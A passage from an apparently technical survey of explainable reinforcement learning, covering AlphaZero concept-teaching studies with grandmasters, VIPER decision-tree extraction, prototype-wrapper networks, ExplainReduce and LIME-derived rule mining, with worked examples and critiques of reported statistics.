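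In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn can chase it away, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

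A second puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move, and several moves later White sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as improving the placement of the pieces and exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but add that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Their graph of how the concept relates to ideas that already have names links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, though these links clarify the concept only a little.

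### Four players, before and after

The four participants were grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. In the first phase, each player solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. Each player worked on different concepts, 13 in all.

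| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One said that the positions were very complicated and that it was not easy to understand what to do. They described an idea as hard to spot even when they could see the solution.

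All four players improved, but that would happen by chance one time in sixteen if each player were as likely to get worse as better. Counting by concept gives more data. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

That standard error looks too small. Gains come in whole puzzles, so eleven extra solutions spread over eight rises, three ties and two falls must give a standard error of at least about 0.32. At 0.32 the gain is still significant (p ≈ 0.02), but a more uneven spread of the same eleven solutions could raise p above the usual threshold of 0.05. A sign test, which counts only the rises and falls, gives p = 0.11. The evidence for a real improvement is therefore suggestive at best, and Schut and colleagues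 ask readers to treat the study as a proof of concept.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because the players' individual answers are private and AlphaZero's code and games belong to the company. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) partly gets around this by extending the search for concepts in lines of play to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. The paper comes with code.

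### Could practice explain the gain?

If the improvement is real, the players may have quickly learned what kind of answers this test rewarded. World champions have solved chess puzzles all their lives, so a dozen more would hardly sharpen their general skill. But in these puzzles the natural move was often wrong and the answer was often a strange, quiet one, so a player might simply have learned to distrust the first idea that came to mind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players look for unobvious moves anyway and should be hard to influence in this way. Such players still have to decide when to trust an unobvious move, though, and the second phase showed them that in these puzzles it is usually right to do so.

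The grandmaster study can't separate the effect of choosing positions by concept from the effect of seeing any strong, surprising play by AlphaZero. The experiment with the student network included a comparison with random positions, which the grandmaster study lacked. If some grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's lines in random positions from its games and then taken the same final test, the difference between the groups would have shown how much the choice of examples mattered. Testing each player on a concept they had not studied would have served the same purpose without extra participants.

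A later experiment did have a control group, though its task was much easier. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of points, where each link carried a reward of between −50 and 400. Someone who avoids losses can earn at most 2,000, from ten links worth 200, while accepting three losses of 50 gives access to the links worth 400 and a total of up to 2,650. A deep Q-learning agent found the strategy of accepting losses after about five minutes of training, but only one of the 600 people in groups without an agent discovered it.

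Each group consisted of five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were agents. People in later generations picked a player from the generation before, watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. Afterwards they solved new networks. The all-human groups followed the same routine with human demonstrators, so both kinds of group had equal practice. People who could learn directly from the agents scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in the all-human groups, and three generations later the advantage was still about 229 points.

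Examples from an agent can thus teach people a rule they almost never learn from practice alone, even when nobody states it. However, that rule, "take small losses early," is very short. In pilot tests, Brinkmann and colleagues found that participants could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves, and AlphaZero's plans are more like those strategies.

### Playing the move and knowing why

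In the chess study, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The scores therefore measure how well the players could predict the agent, which is much of what a user wants from an explanation. They don't show whether the players became stronger, and they are weak evidence that anyone understood the concept.

The researchers also asked the players at each stage to summarise their thinking in their own words, which gives some evidence of understanding beyond the moves themselves. After studying the line with the pawn sacrifice, one player could explain that the queen move stops a knight's advance, protects a pawn and prepares the sacrifice. This explains that one move well, but not what the puzzle has in common with the one about the bishop. The same player's score on that concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

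Every puzzle in the final test was an example of a concept the player had just studied, and none was a position where using that concept would be a mistake. The test therefore could not distinguish players who had learned when a concept applies from players who had begun to use it everywhere, a difference that could decide a real game.

Been Kim, who also worked on the chess paper, proposes a more demanding test with Hewitt and colleagues in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). A person looks at a new position and predicts whether the concept is present. In chess, anyone with access to the network can check the prediction by comparing the position against v. The test would have to include positions where the concept is absent. Where there is no way to check the predictions, Kim and colleagues would instead measure results, such as whether a player's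 rating rises.

Brinkmann and colleagues measured understanding more directly by asking people to write down their strategy. In the groups that had started with agents, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation mentioned deliberately accepting losses, compared with almost nobody in the other groups. People in the agent groups who didn't mention it may have copied the moves without seeing the principle, or may not have bothered to explain it because they knew no later player would read their answer.

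We may not yet have the right words for AlphaZero's concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's late layers. If the same is true of those layers, any short description of the concepts they found will be imprecise. Lomasov and colleagues also note that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions. The network they examined dropped closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so what looks like a general idea in a network may depend on familiar patterns.

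The players could see AlphaZero's line but could not find out what was wrong with their own. Schut and colleagues suggest letting them play their preferred move and see AlphaZero's reply. A grandmaster who had moved the bishop to its natural square immediately could then have tried the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn still on its starting square, and seen why it fails.

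## Replacing the network with a decision tree or a set of prototypes

In the chess study, AlphaZero's network chose every move, and the selected positions only illustrated its choices. Other researchers replaced the network with a model designed to be readable, so that anyone asking why the system acted can inspect the model that made the decision. This only helps if the new model performs about as well as the network and people can read it.

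A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, until it reaches a leaf that specifies an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a trained policy into a tree, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They mainly wanted to prove that a controller is safe, and they used trees because standard software can check a tree far more easily than a neural network.

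### Why copying recorded play fails

The obvious way to build the tree is to record the agent's choices and fit the tree to them. Such a tree can match the agent's choice in nearly every recorded state and still fail once it takes control. Suppose a driving agent always keeps to the middle of its lane. The tree copies it with small errors and drifts half a metre to the right, into a state that was never recorded. It has no example of how to steer back, so it is likely to err again and drift further. Even if the tree errs in only 1% of familiar states, 63% of 100-step runs will contain at least one error, and any error can take it into unfamiliar states.

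An older algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, repairs this by collecting data in the states the copy reaches. The engineer fits a first tree to the agent's own runs, then puts that tree in control and records what the agent would have done in every state the tree visits. When the tree drifts to the right, the new records show how the agent would steer back. The engineer adds these records to the earlier ones, fits a new tree to all of them, and repeats. VIPER uses the same loop, and for the game of Pong it ran 80 rounds of ten runs each. The loop needs an agent that can be queried in any state and, in practice, a simulator, because the early trees will crash.

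### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts all wrong actions equally. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from the stored states, and a state's chance of selection is proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where V(s) is the value of the state if the agent follows its own policy. If the agent always takes its highest-valued action, this weight is the gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. It is the most that a single wrong action could cost in that state.

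Two invented states for the robot near the staircase show what the weighting does:

| | Corridor | In front of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | 90 | 10 |
| Value of "up" | 5.00 | 3.87 |
| Value of "down" | 4.90 | 5.90 |
| Weight w(s) | 0.10 | 2.03 |
| Share of the new sample | 31% | 69% |

Suppose the tree is so small that it must give the same action in both states. A tree fitted to the original records learns "up", which matches the agent in 90 of 100 cases and loses 10 × 2.03 = 20.3 units of value. A tree fitted to the weighted sample learns "down", which matches the agent in only 10 cases but loses 90 × 0.10 = 9 units. A slightly larger tree could get both states right with one test. But in a real task, no tree small enough to read can be right in every state, and the weighting determines where it makes its mistakes.

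A single very bad action inflates this weight, just as it inflates the importance of a clip. For agents without action values, VIPER instead uses the log probability that the policy gives each action.

### Matching actions and matching returns

Bastani and colleagues prove that a copy can agree with the agent on almost every action and still earn almost none of its reward, or the reverse. In their example, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor of, say, 19 squares. An exit below the second square from the left end gives a reward of 30, and the right end gives 29.5. The agent walks left and takes the exit. A copy that always moves left agrees with the agent in nine of the ten squares it visits, but it walks past the exit and earns nothing. A copy that always moves right agrees in one of ten squares and earns 29.5.

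They also show that another measure does track the return. For each state the copy visits, it subtracts the agent's estimated value of the copy's action from the value of the agent's own choice. The sum of these differences over a run equals, on average, how much less reward the copy earns than the agent. The share of matching actions is easier to compute and explain, but it can't replace this sum.

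For a version of the weighted algorithm, Bastani and colleagues prove that the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, as long as the copy is accurate in the critical states. The comparable bound for DAgger can grow with the square of the length. However, the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees lack, so the evidence for VIPER is experimental.

### What the trees achieved

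| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score as VIPER. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459, so most of the nodes in VIPER's full tree were needed only to gain the last point. The comparison with the network is imperfect because the network played Pong from raw images, while the tree was given the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle directly.

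For simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, the researchers wrote the rules of the game and the tree as one set of linear inequalities. They used a solver to search for any starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers identified the region where the tree chose badly and added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. A second run of the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. This is close to the ideal case for an engineer, who can find a fault in a readable model, correct it by hand and prove that it is gone.

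The other proofs are narrower. In cart-pole, the solver used a simplified version of the physics to show that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of the game, so they could only measure how far a state could shift before the tree changed its action. This took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, the same kind of check took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states, and the check on the fifth hadn't finished after an hour.

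These results apply only to the tree. The losing start in simplified Pong was not a fault of the original network, which may have other undiscovered faults. To benefit from the proof, an engineer has to run the tree instead of the network.

### Harder tasks and longer trees

VIPER did less well in later tests on harder tasks. Vamshi and Yang (2026) used it as a baseline in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task, VIPER's tree scored −423, while the agent scored 215. On a task with a two-legged walking robot, the tree scored −92 and the agent scored 312. They list no VIPER score for the two tasks that use images.

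These figures probably make trees look worse than they are. Random thrusts typically score around −200 in Lunar Lander, so a tree that scores −423 does worse than random, which suggests a bad fit more than a limit on what trees can represent. The tree for the half-cheetah, a comparable control problem, kept 96% of the network's return, but it needed 9,757 nodes, which is too many for anyone to read.

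*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any tree is readable in the sense that one can list the tests that led to an action, but a person can't work out a deep tree's action unaided. The Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves. If it were balanced, each decision would take only eight or nine tests, so a user could check any one move in a minute but could not keep the whole policy in mind. Smaller trees may do as well, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available compromise between size and performance. Size isn't the only obstacle, though, since VIPER's rules often left people unsure in the Pac-Man study by Luss and colleagues.

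### Explaining one decision in words

A language model can turn the tests behind a decision into a sentence. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil an agent into a tree with DAgger, extract the path of tests for the current state, and give that path to a language model along with a description of the game. In their main task, a medic and an engineer search a grid of 20 rooms for victims, some under rubble. One example path for the engineer contains 32 conditions, 30 of which matter little, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 2)". The written explanation keeps only what seems to matter, that the engineer is moving east towards a room with rubble.

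The explanation can't be more accurate than the tree it comes from. In the search-and-rescue task, the trees chose the same action as the agent in 83% to 96% of cases when the agent responded to its surroundings, and in 100% when it followed a fixed route. Accuracy was 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, where an agent has to walk to a red ball. All of these agents were hand-written programs, which let the researchers check the explanations against known reasons. A trained neural network may be harder to imitate with a tree than a program that already consists of rules.

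Zhang and colleagues produce an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. At 83% accuracy, about one decision in six gets no explanation. Users will probably want some of these decisions explained, because people ask about moves that break the usual pattern. If mismatches occurred independently, a tree with 83% accuracy would match the agent for ten steps in a row only about 15% of the time.

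Matching the agent's action doesn't show that the tree has matched the reason for it either. An engineer walking east might be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room, and a tree whose rule named the wrong destination would still pass the check. The user would discover the mistake only a step later, when the agent turned the other way.

The researchers tested such ambiguous states deliberately. When the agents were exploring first and leaving rubble for later, explanations based on the tree's path named the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases. Without the path, GPT-4 got none right, with or without samples of the agent's behaviour, because it relied on the common-sense assumption that a rescuer would go for the rubble. The tree therefore supplied information about this particular agent's strategy, but much less about what it would do next. When the rescue-first agents were about to complete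 a goal, GPT-4 predicted their next action correctly in only 40% of cases, because the path contained little beyond the tests for the current move.

In a study with 29 participants, mostly students, people predicted the agent's next move more accurately with these explanations than with no explanation, the plain list of tests, or explanations based on samples of behaviour. The odds ratios range from 4 to 18, but the main text and the appendix assign them to different comparisons, so only the direction of each effect is clear. The explanations did about as well as those written by a human expert, but this comparison rested on only 16 cases in which the two led to different outcomes.

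Participants were much worse at judging the explanations than at using them. They found explanations based on samples of behaviour about as helpful as those based on the tree, even though they made worse predictions with the samples. In interviews, some said they knew that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That is reasonable for predicting the next move, but users who can't recognise false explanations won't know when one is too unfaithful to be useful.

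### Acting by comparison with examples

A decision tree needs features that a person can name, but an agent that drives from camera images has no such features. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) keep most of the agent's network and change only how it reaches a decision. Their prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net) must choose actions by comparing the current state with examples that people have chosen.

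Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the architecture step by step. The original network converts the state into a list of numbers, which its last layer would normally turn into an action. PW-Net removes that layer. For each action, a person picks one or more prototypes, such as a picture of a right-hand bend for steering right. A small linear layer for each prototype converts the network's numbers into a new list, and PW-Net measures the distance d between this list and the one for the prototype. The similarity is

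sim = ln[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when d is zero. PW-Net multiplies each similarity by a weight that a person has set, and the sum gives the action.

Suppose ε is 0.01, the right-hand bend has a weight of 1, and a left-hand bend has a weight of −1. A state at distance 1 from the right-hand bend and distance 3 from the left-hand bend has similarities of 0.68 and 0.10 to them. The weighted sum is 0.68 − 0.10 = 0.58, so the car steers to the right. At distance 0 from the right-hand bend, the similarity would be 4.61, so a close match dominates the sum. Training changes only the small linear layers, which learn to reproduce the original agent's actions.

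Kenny and colleagues report that the wrapper doesn't worsen performance. Borzillo and colleagues found the same in a car-racing game, where PW-Net scored 218.6 and the agent 218.4. In Pong, PW-Net chose the agent's action 89% of the time and scored 10.7 against the agent's 11.9, a small but clear loss. Their own variant, which learns its prototypes, matched the agent slightly less often (88%) but scored 13.0, so here too the closer copy of the agent's actions had the lower return.

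### Which examples to compare with

Choosing prototypes by hand is practical for pictures of a road but much harder for a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of joint angles and speeds. Vamshi and Yang therefore select them automatically. They run the agent, store its internal representation of each state with the action it took, and train a small network to rearrange these representations. One part of the training draws states with the same action towards a common centre and pushes other states away. Another part keeps states close together if they lie on the same locally flat patch of the data. The method then uses the real state nearest to each action's centre as the prototype for that action.

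| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | PW-Net with automatic selection | PW-Net with prototypes learned during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −10.2 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| Walking robot | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | 197.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | 131.0 |

In the third column, people chose the prototypes for car racing and Pong. For the other two tasks, the researchers used the recorded states closest to a pure example of each action. When they used cluster centres instead, the return fell to −1.6 in car racing and to −19.5 in Pong, where the minimum is −21. The wrapper's performance therefore depends on its prototypes, and states that are typical of an action can be poor choices.

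When several controls act at once, as in the walking robot, the automatic method labels a state by the control with the largest magnitude and ignores its direction. A prototype for a knee joint therefore shows the robot moving that knee hard, but the knee could be bending or straightening.

### Did the examples help people?

Kenny and colleagues found in a user study that PW-Net led to better task performance and better-calibrated trust than standard explanation methods or no explanation. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an agent where it will succeed and not where it will fail.

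Vamshi and Yang tested this on the car-racing agent with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the automatically selected prototypes, and the other received only a short text. Everyone rated how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes. Ten came from the normal game and ten from a version with new kinds of road and red obstacles, where the agent failed. The two groups gave similar ratings for the normal scenes. In the altered scenes, people who had seen the prototypes recognised the danger more often, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety.

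This is useful evidence, but the text may account for some of the difference. The second group read that the car had learned from "millions of simulations", which could have raised their confidence. The pictures may also have helped for reasons that have little to do with how PW-Net works. A person who sees several examples of ordinary road, none with a red obstacle, can guess that the car never learned about obstacles, and any typical training pictures might support the same guess. To test whether the comparisons themselves matter, researchers could show a third group ordinary training pictures that the wrapper doesn't use.

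### Similarity that people can't see

The main argument for PW-Net is that its explanations are faithful by construction. It computes its action from the same similarity scores that it gives as the explanation, so the explanation can't disagree with the decision. A surrogate fitted afterwards imitates the agent and can be wrong about it, as the trees of Zhang and colleagues are in up to a quarter of cases. VIPER's tree is also faithful by construction if it chooses the actions, but if the network chooses them and the tree only explains them, the tree is a surrogate and may be wrong. PW-Net's explanations are likewise guaranteed to be faithful only to its own decisions, and in Pong it chose a different action from the original agent about 11% of the time.

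The weak point of PW-Net's explanations is their measure of similarity, which compares lists of numbers produced by the original network and the linear layers. A user who sees two pictures of a road assumes that the car responded to the bend they share, but the numbers may reflect the colour of the grass or something with no name. The linear layers are also trained to reproduce the agent's actions, so they will tend to place two states close together if the agent steers right in both. "It steered right because this state resembles that one" is then partly circular, since the steering is part of what makes the states count as similar.

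Research on image classifiers gives this objection some support. *PIP Net Patch Based Intuitive Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nauta, 2023) describes a "semantic gap" in earlier prototype methods between similarity inside the network and visual similarity. In a user study reported in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2023), people did not find many of the learned prototypes useful for understanding the model. Human-chosen prototypes avoid part of this problem because each picture makes sense on its own, but they don't show how the network compares that picture with anything else.

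For an agent, some of the gap is unavoidable. States that look different can call for the same action for the same reason, and a small detail can decide the game between states that otherwise look alike. *ProtoX*, which fits prototypes to an agent after it has been trained, therefore learns which situations are similar as well as which states look similar. This may be closer to how the agent works, but the user sees pairs of pictures with no visible connection.

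Training an agent with prototypes from the start leaves no earlier agent to misrepresent, but if the similarity is learned, the user still can't see what makes two states alike. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly, more than those that fit a surrogate. *This State Looks Like That* trains an agent that computes each action as a blend of the actions attached to its prototypes, weighted by similarity, and the agent performs as well as a standard one. An engineer can test what the similarity depends on by changing the picture, for example by straightening the bend while leaving the grass alone, and checking whether the similarity falls.

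Kenny's (2024) later wrapper, CW-Net, explains a car's behaviour with named concepts instead of example pictures. On a real self-driving car, the explanations helped the driver predict what the car would do. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a car that stopped for a cyclist. The explanation showed that the driving model had not noticed the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because a separate emergency brake took over, though anyone watching would have concluded that the model had noticed the cyclist. Knowing what the model missed, a safety driver can slow down earlier the next time a cyclist appears, and engineers know to repair the model's detection of cyclists.

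## Reducing many local explanations to a few simple models

A tree that imitates an agent everywhere tends to be either inaccurate or too long to read. An alternative is to keep several very small models and use each one only where it works. LIME can fit such a model near any state, but explaining five hundred states this way produces five hundred models, which is too many to read. Seppäläinen and colleagues designed ExplainReduce to reduce such a collection to about five models.

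The idea came from SLISEMAP, an earlier method that fits a simple model to every data point and arranges the points on a flat map so that those with similar models lie close together. For most points, the neighbours' models were almost as accurate as the point's own. This suggests that one model can serve many points, which would make most of the models redundant.

### A table of errors

ExplainReduce works with any local method whose models can make predictions at points other than the ones they explain. It runs every local model on every data point and records how far each prediction is from the complex model's output, in a table with one row per local model and one column per point. It then chooses which k rows to keep, without fitting any new models.

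An invented table with three models and six states shows how the choice works:

| Error in state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Suppose errors of up to 0.5 are acceptable. Model A is then accurate enough in states 1 to 4, B in states 1, 2 and 5, and C in states 3, 4 and 6. If only two models can be kept, B and C give the most coverage, since together they cover all six states, while A with either of the others covers only five.

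Coverage treats a barely acceptable fit and an excellent one alike. A second objective, minimum loss, is the average error when the best model in the set handles each point:

L(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ minᵢ∈S ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), ŷⱼ)

For B and C this average is 0.40. For A and B it is only 0.28, although neither of them is any use in state 6. The third objective, called balanced, combines the other two:

U(S) = λ C(S, ε) + (1 − λ) (L₀ − L(S)) / L₀

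Here L₀ is the average error of a baseline, such as one model for all the data, and λ sets the weight given to coverage. Seppäläinen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and found that its value has little effect on the results. If L₀ is 0.9, the pair B and C scores 0.78, and the pair A and B scores 0.76.

### Choosing models one at a time

There are about 255 billion ways to choose five models out of 500, so ExplainReduce uses a greedy search. It repeatedly adds the model that improves the objective most, which takes only about 2,500 comparisons. In the example, a greedy search for coverage picks A first because it covers four states. Either of the other models then adds only one more, so the search covers five states, although the best pair covers six.

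A greedy search guarantees a minimum share of the best possible coverage. Suppose the best k models together cover M points. They cover any of those points that the search has missed so far, so at least one of them must cover at least 1/k of the missed points. The search picks the model that adds the most new points, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to M. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of M. With two models, greedy coverage is therefore at least 75% of the best possible, and in the example it reaches 83%. The guarantee is 67% with five models and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows.

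This argument works because adding a model never makes a covered point uncovered. For minimum loss, the guarantee is much weaker because it applies only to the reduction in error from the starting point. If the starting error is 1.0 and the best five models would reduce it to 0.1, the guarantee still allows an error of 0.39.

The greedy search usually does better than that. When choosing five of 100 LIME models, the researchers could compute the best possible set on four datasets. The greedy search's coverage averaged 97% to 99% of the optimum. When it minimised loss instead, its average error was 1.25 to 2.08 times the optimum on the data used to choose the models, but at most 1.2 times on new data.

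Ribeiro and colleagues had already given LIME a greedy method, called submodular pick, for choosing which explanations to show. It scores each feature by its importance across all the explanations, then picks cases whose explanations together include as many high-scoring features as possible. This gives a person a varied set to look at, but the set can include every important feature even if none of its models is accurate for most of the data. ExplainReduce selects for accuracy, so the models it keeps can also make predictions.

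### Tests on ordinary prediction tasks

Seppäläinen and colleagues tried the method on twelve datasets. Six involve predicting a number, such as a car's resale price, and six involve predicting a category, such as whether an email is spam. The complex models included neural networks and random forests. Starting from 500 local explanations, about five models were usually enough to match the full set's error on new data, and sometimes their error was lower. Keeping more than five brought little gain. The two searches that took loss into account did better than the search for coverage alone, and all three did better than choosing at random.

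Five models can outperform the 500 they came from on new points. A likely reason is that a new point takes its model from the nearest training point, and in the full set that model may be accurate at hardly any other point, whereas ExplainReduce keeps models that work for many points.

In two of the tests, the researchers could check whether the selected models made sense. They generated one dataset from four groups of points, each with its own linear formula, and the selected models came close to the original formulas. Another dataset contained simulated particle collisions, and the complex model had to tell whether a spray of particles came from a quark or a gluon. Four models replaced 500, and their weights agreed with the physics. For example, gluons generally produce wider sprays than quarks, and the model for the clearest cases gave width a high weight.

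The results for the Adult dataset are more mixed. The task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A single linear model for everyone had a lower error on new data than the full set of local models, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the training points. The local models had better coverage and a lower error on the training data.

These results are compatible because high coverage only means that some model in the set fits each point, and finding that model requires the complex model's answer. For a new person, ExplainReduce instead uses the model assigned to the most similar person in the training data. If this rule selects models that fit poorly, a set with excellent coverage can still predict worse than a single mediocre model. Comparing the set's prediction error with the error from choosing the best model for each new point would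 show how much of the error comes from the nearest-neighbour rule.

None of the twelve tests involves a reinforcement-learning agent. In each, a model makes predictions on a fixed dataset, and no prediction affects which case comes next.

### Applying the method to a policy

To use ExplainReduce on an agent, an engineer must choose which states to put in the table. States recorded during the agent's runs are the obvious source, but most of them may be uneventful. In the VIPER example, a model that is accurate only in the corridor would cover 90% of the robot's 100 stored records, but only 31% if each record were weighted in proportion to how bad a mistake there could be. The greedy guarantee still holds with such weights, because the argument for it applies to total weight as well as to the number of points.

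LIME fits each local model to altered copies of a state, some of which may be impossible, such as a robot standing inside a wall. The agent never trained on such states, so its responses to them may be arbitrary. SLISEMAP avoids this problem by fitting its local models only to recorded data.

Next, the engineer needs a measure of distance between states to match each new state to the right model. Two positions on either side of a thin wall have almost the same coordinates, but the robot may need to move in opposite directions from them. Counting the moves needed to get from one state to the other would distinguish these positions, but this is harder to compute. With camera images, two frames that differ in only a few pixels can require different actions. Seppäläinen and colleagues advise users to choose a distance that suits their data, but for many agents, finding one would require research.

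The effect of an error also depends on how the few models are used. A mistake produces one wrong explanation if they only explain single decisions. But if they control the agent, or a user relies on them to predict its next ten moves, one mistake can lead to a state far from any that the models were fitted to. The nearest-neighbour rule will still supply a model there, even if it is unsuitable. As in DAgger, an engineer could fit more local models in the states that the reduced set reaches and then run the selection again.

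### Mining rules from LIME explanations

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) builds a partial surrogate from local explanations of deep Q-network agents. The agents played six levels of Pac-Man and drove in five traffic simulations.

The researchers ran each agent for 600 episodes and applied LIME to a sample of its decisions. For each action, they added up the weights LIME gave to each feature to show how much the feature counted for or against that action overall. A rule-learning program built rules one condition at a time, preferring conditions that had a large total LIME weight and separated the states where the agent took the action from the rest. The program learned separate rules for actions the agent avoided, using states where the action had the lowest value. They kept a rule only if it was at least 90% accurate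 and applied in at least 1% of states.

One of the Pac-Man rules is "avoid going north if there is a wall to the north". Another is to go north if there is a pellet that way, the second ghost is to the west, and there is no wall to the north or west. Rules like these let a user predict some of the agent's moves, but not in states where no rule applies.

The researchers also used the rules to look for faults in the agent. If Pac-Man avoids walls to the north, it should avoid walls to the east too. They wrote down such symmetries by hand, and a program turned each Pac-Man rule into four, one for each direction. They then forced the agent to obey each group of rules and checked whether its reward rose significantly. A rise suggests the agent had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in equivalent ones.

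In Pac-Man, 8% to 16% of the groups raised the reward, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated rules. The driving results are less clear. Between 5% and 16% of the groups raised the reward, but random rules did better in three of the five simulations. With a significance threshold of 0.05, up to one in twenty groups with no real effect could pass by chance. That could account for the 5% in the basic highway simulation, but not for the higher figures.

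In two Pac-Man levels, the agent did better when it had to follow the rule "don't go towards a wall if there is no food that way" in all four directions. In the larger level, it had learned versions of the rule for other directions, but these had extra conditions and so applied in fewer situations. This shows an engineer both the fault and a way to fix it.

Tappler and colleagues then combined the most useful groups of rules and compared the result with training the agent for twice as long:

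| Task | Original agent | With rules | With twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Pac-Man, original level without power capsules | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
| Fast highway | 48 | 194 | 74 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 777 | 499 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

The rules clearly helped in most tasks, and longer training would not have replaced them. LIME's contribution is less clear, because the random rules test whether the symmetries matter but no comparison leaves out LIME's weights. A standard rule learner might have found equally useful rules. The extended rules are also meant to differ from the agent's behavior, so they are useful for repairing the agent but not for predicting it.

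### Shapley values and boundary states

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, used local explanations to decide which states to fit a surrogate to. Their explanations are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a team's result among its players. Here the players are the features of a state, and the result is the policy's output. The credit for feature i is

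φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every group C of the other features, and v(C) is the policy's average output when only the features in C are known.

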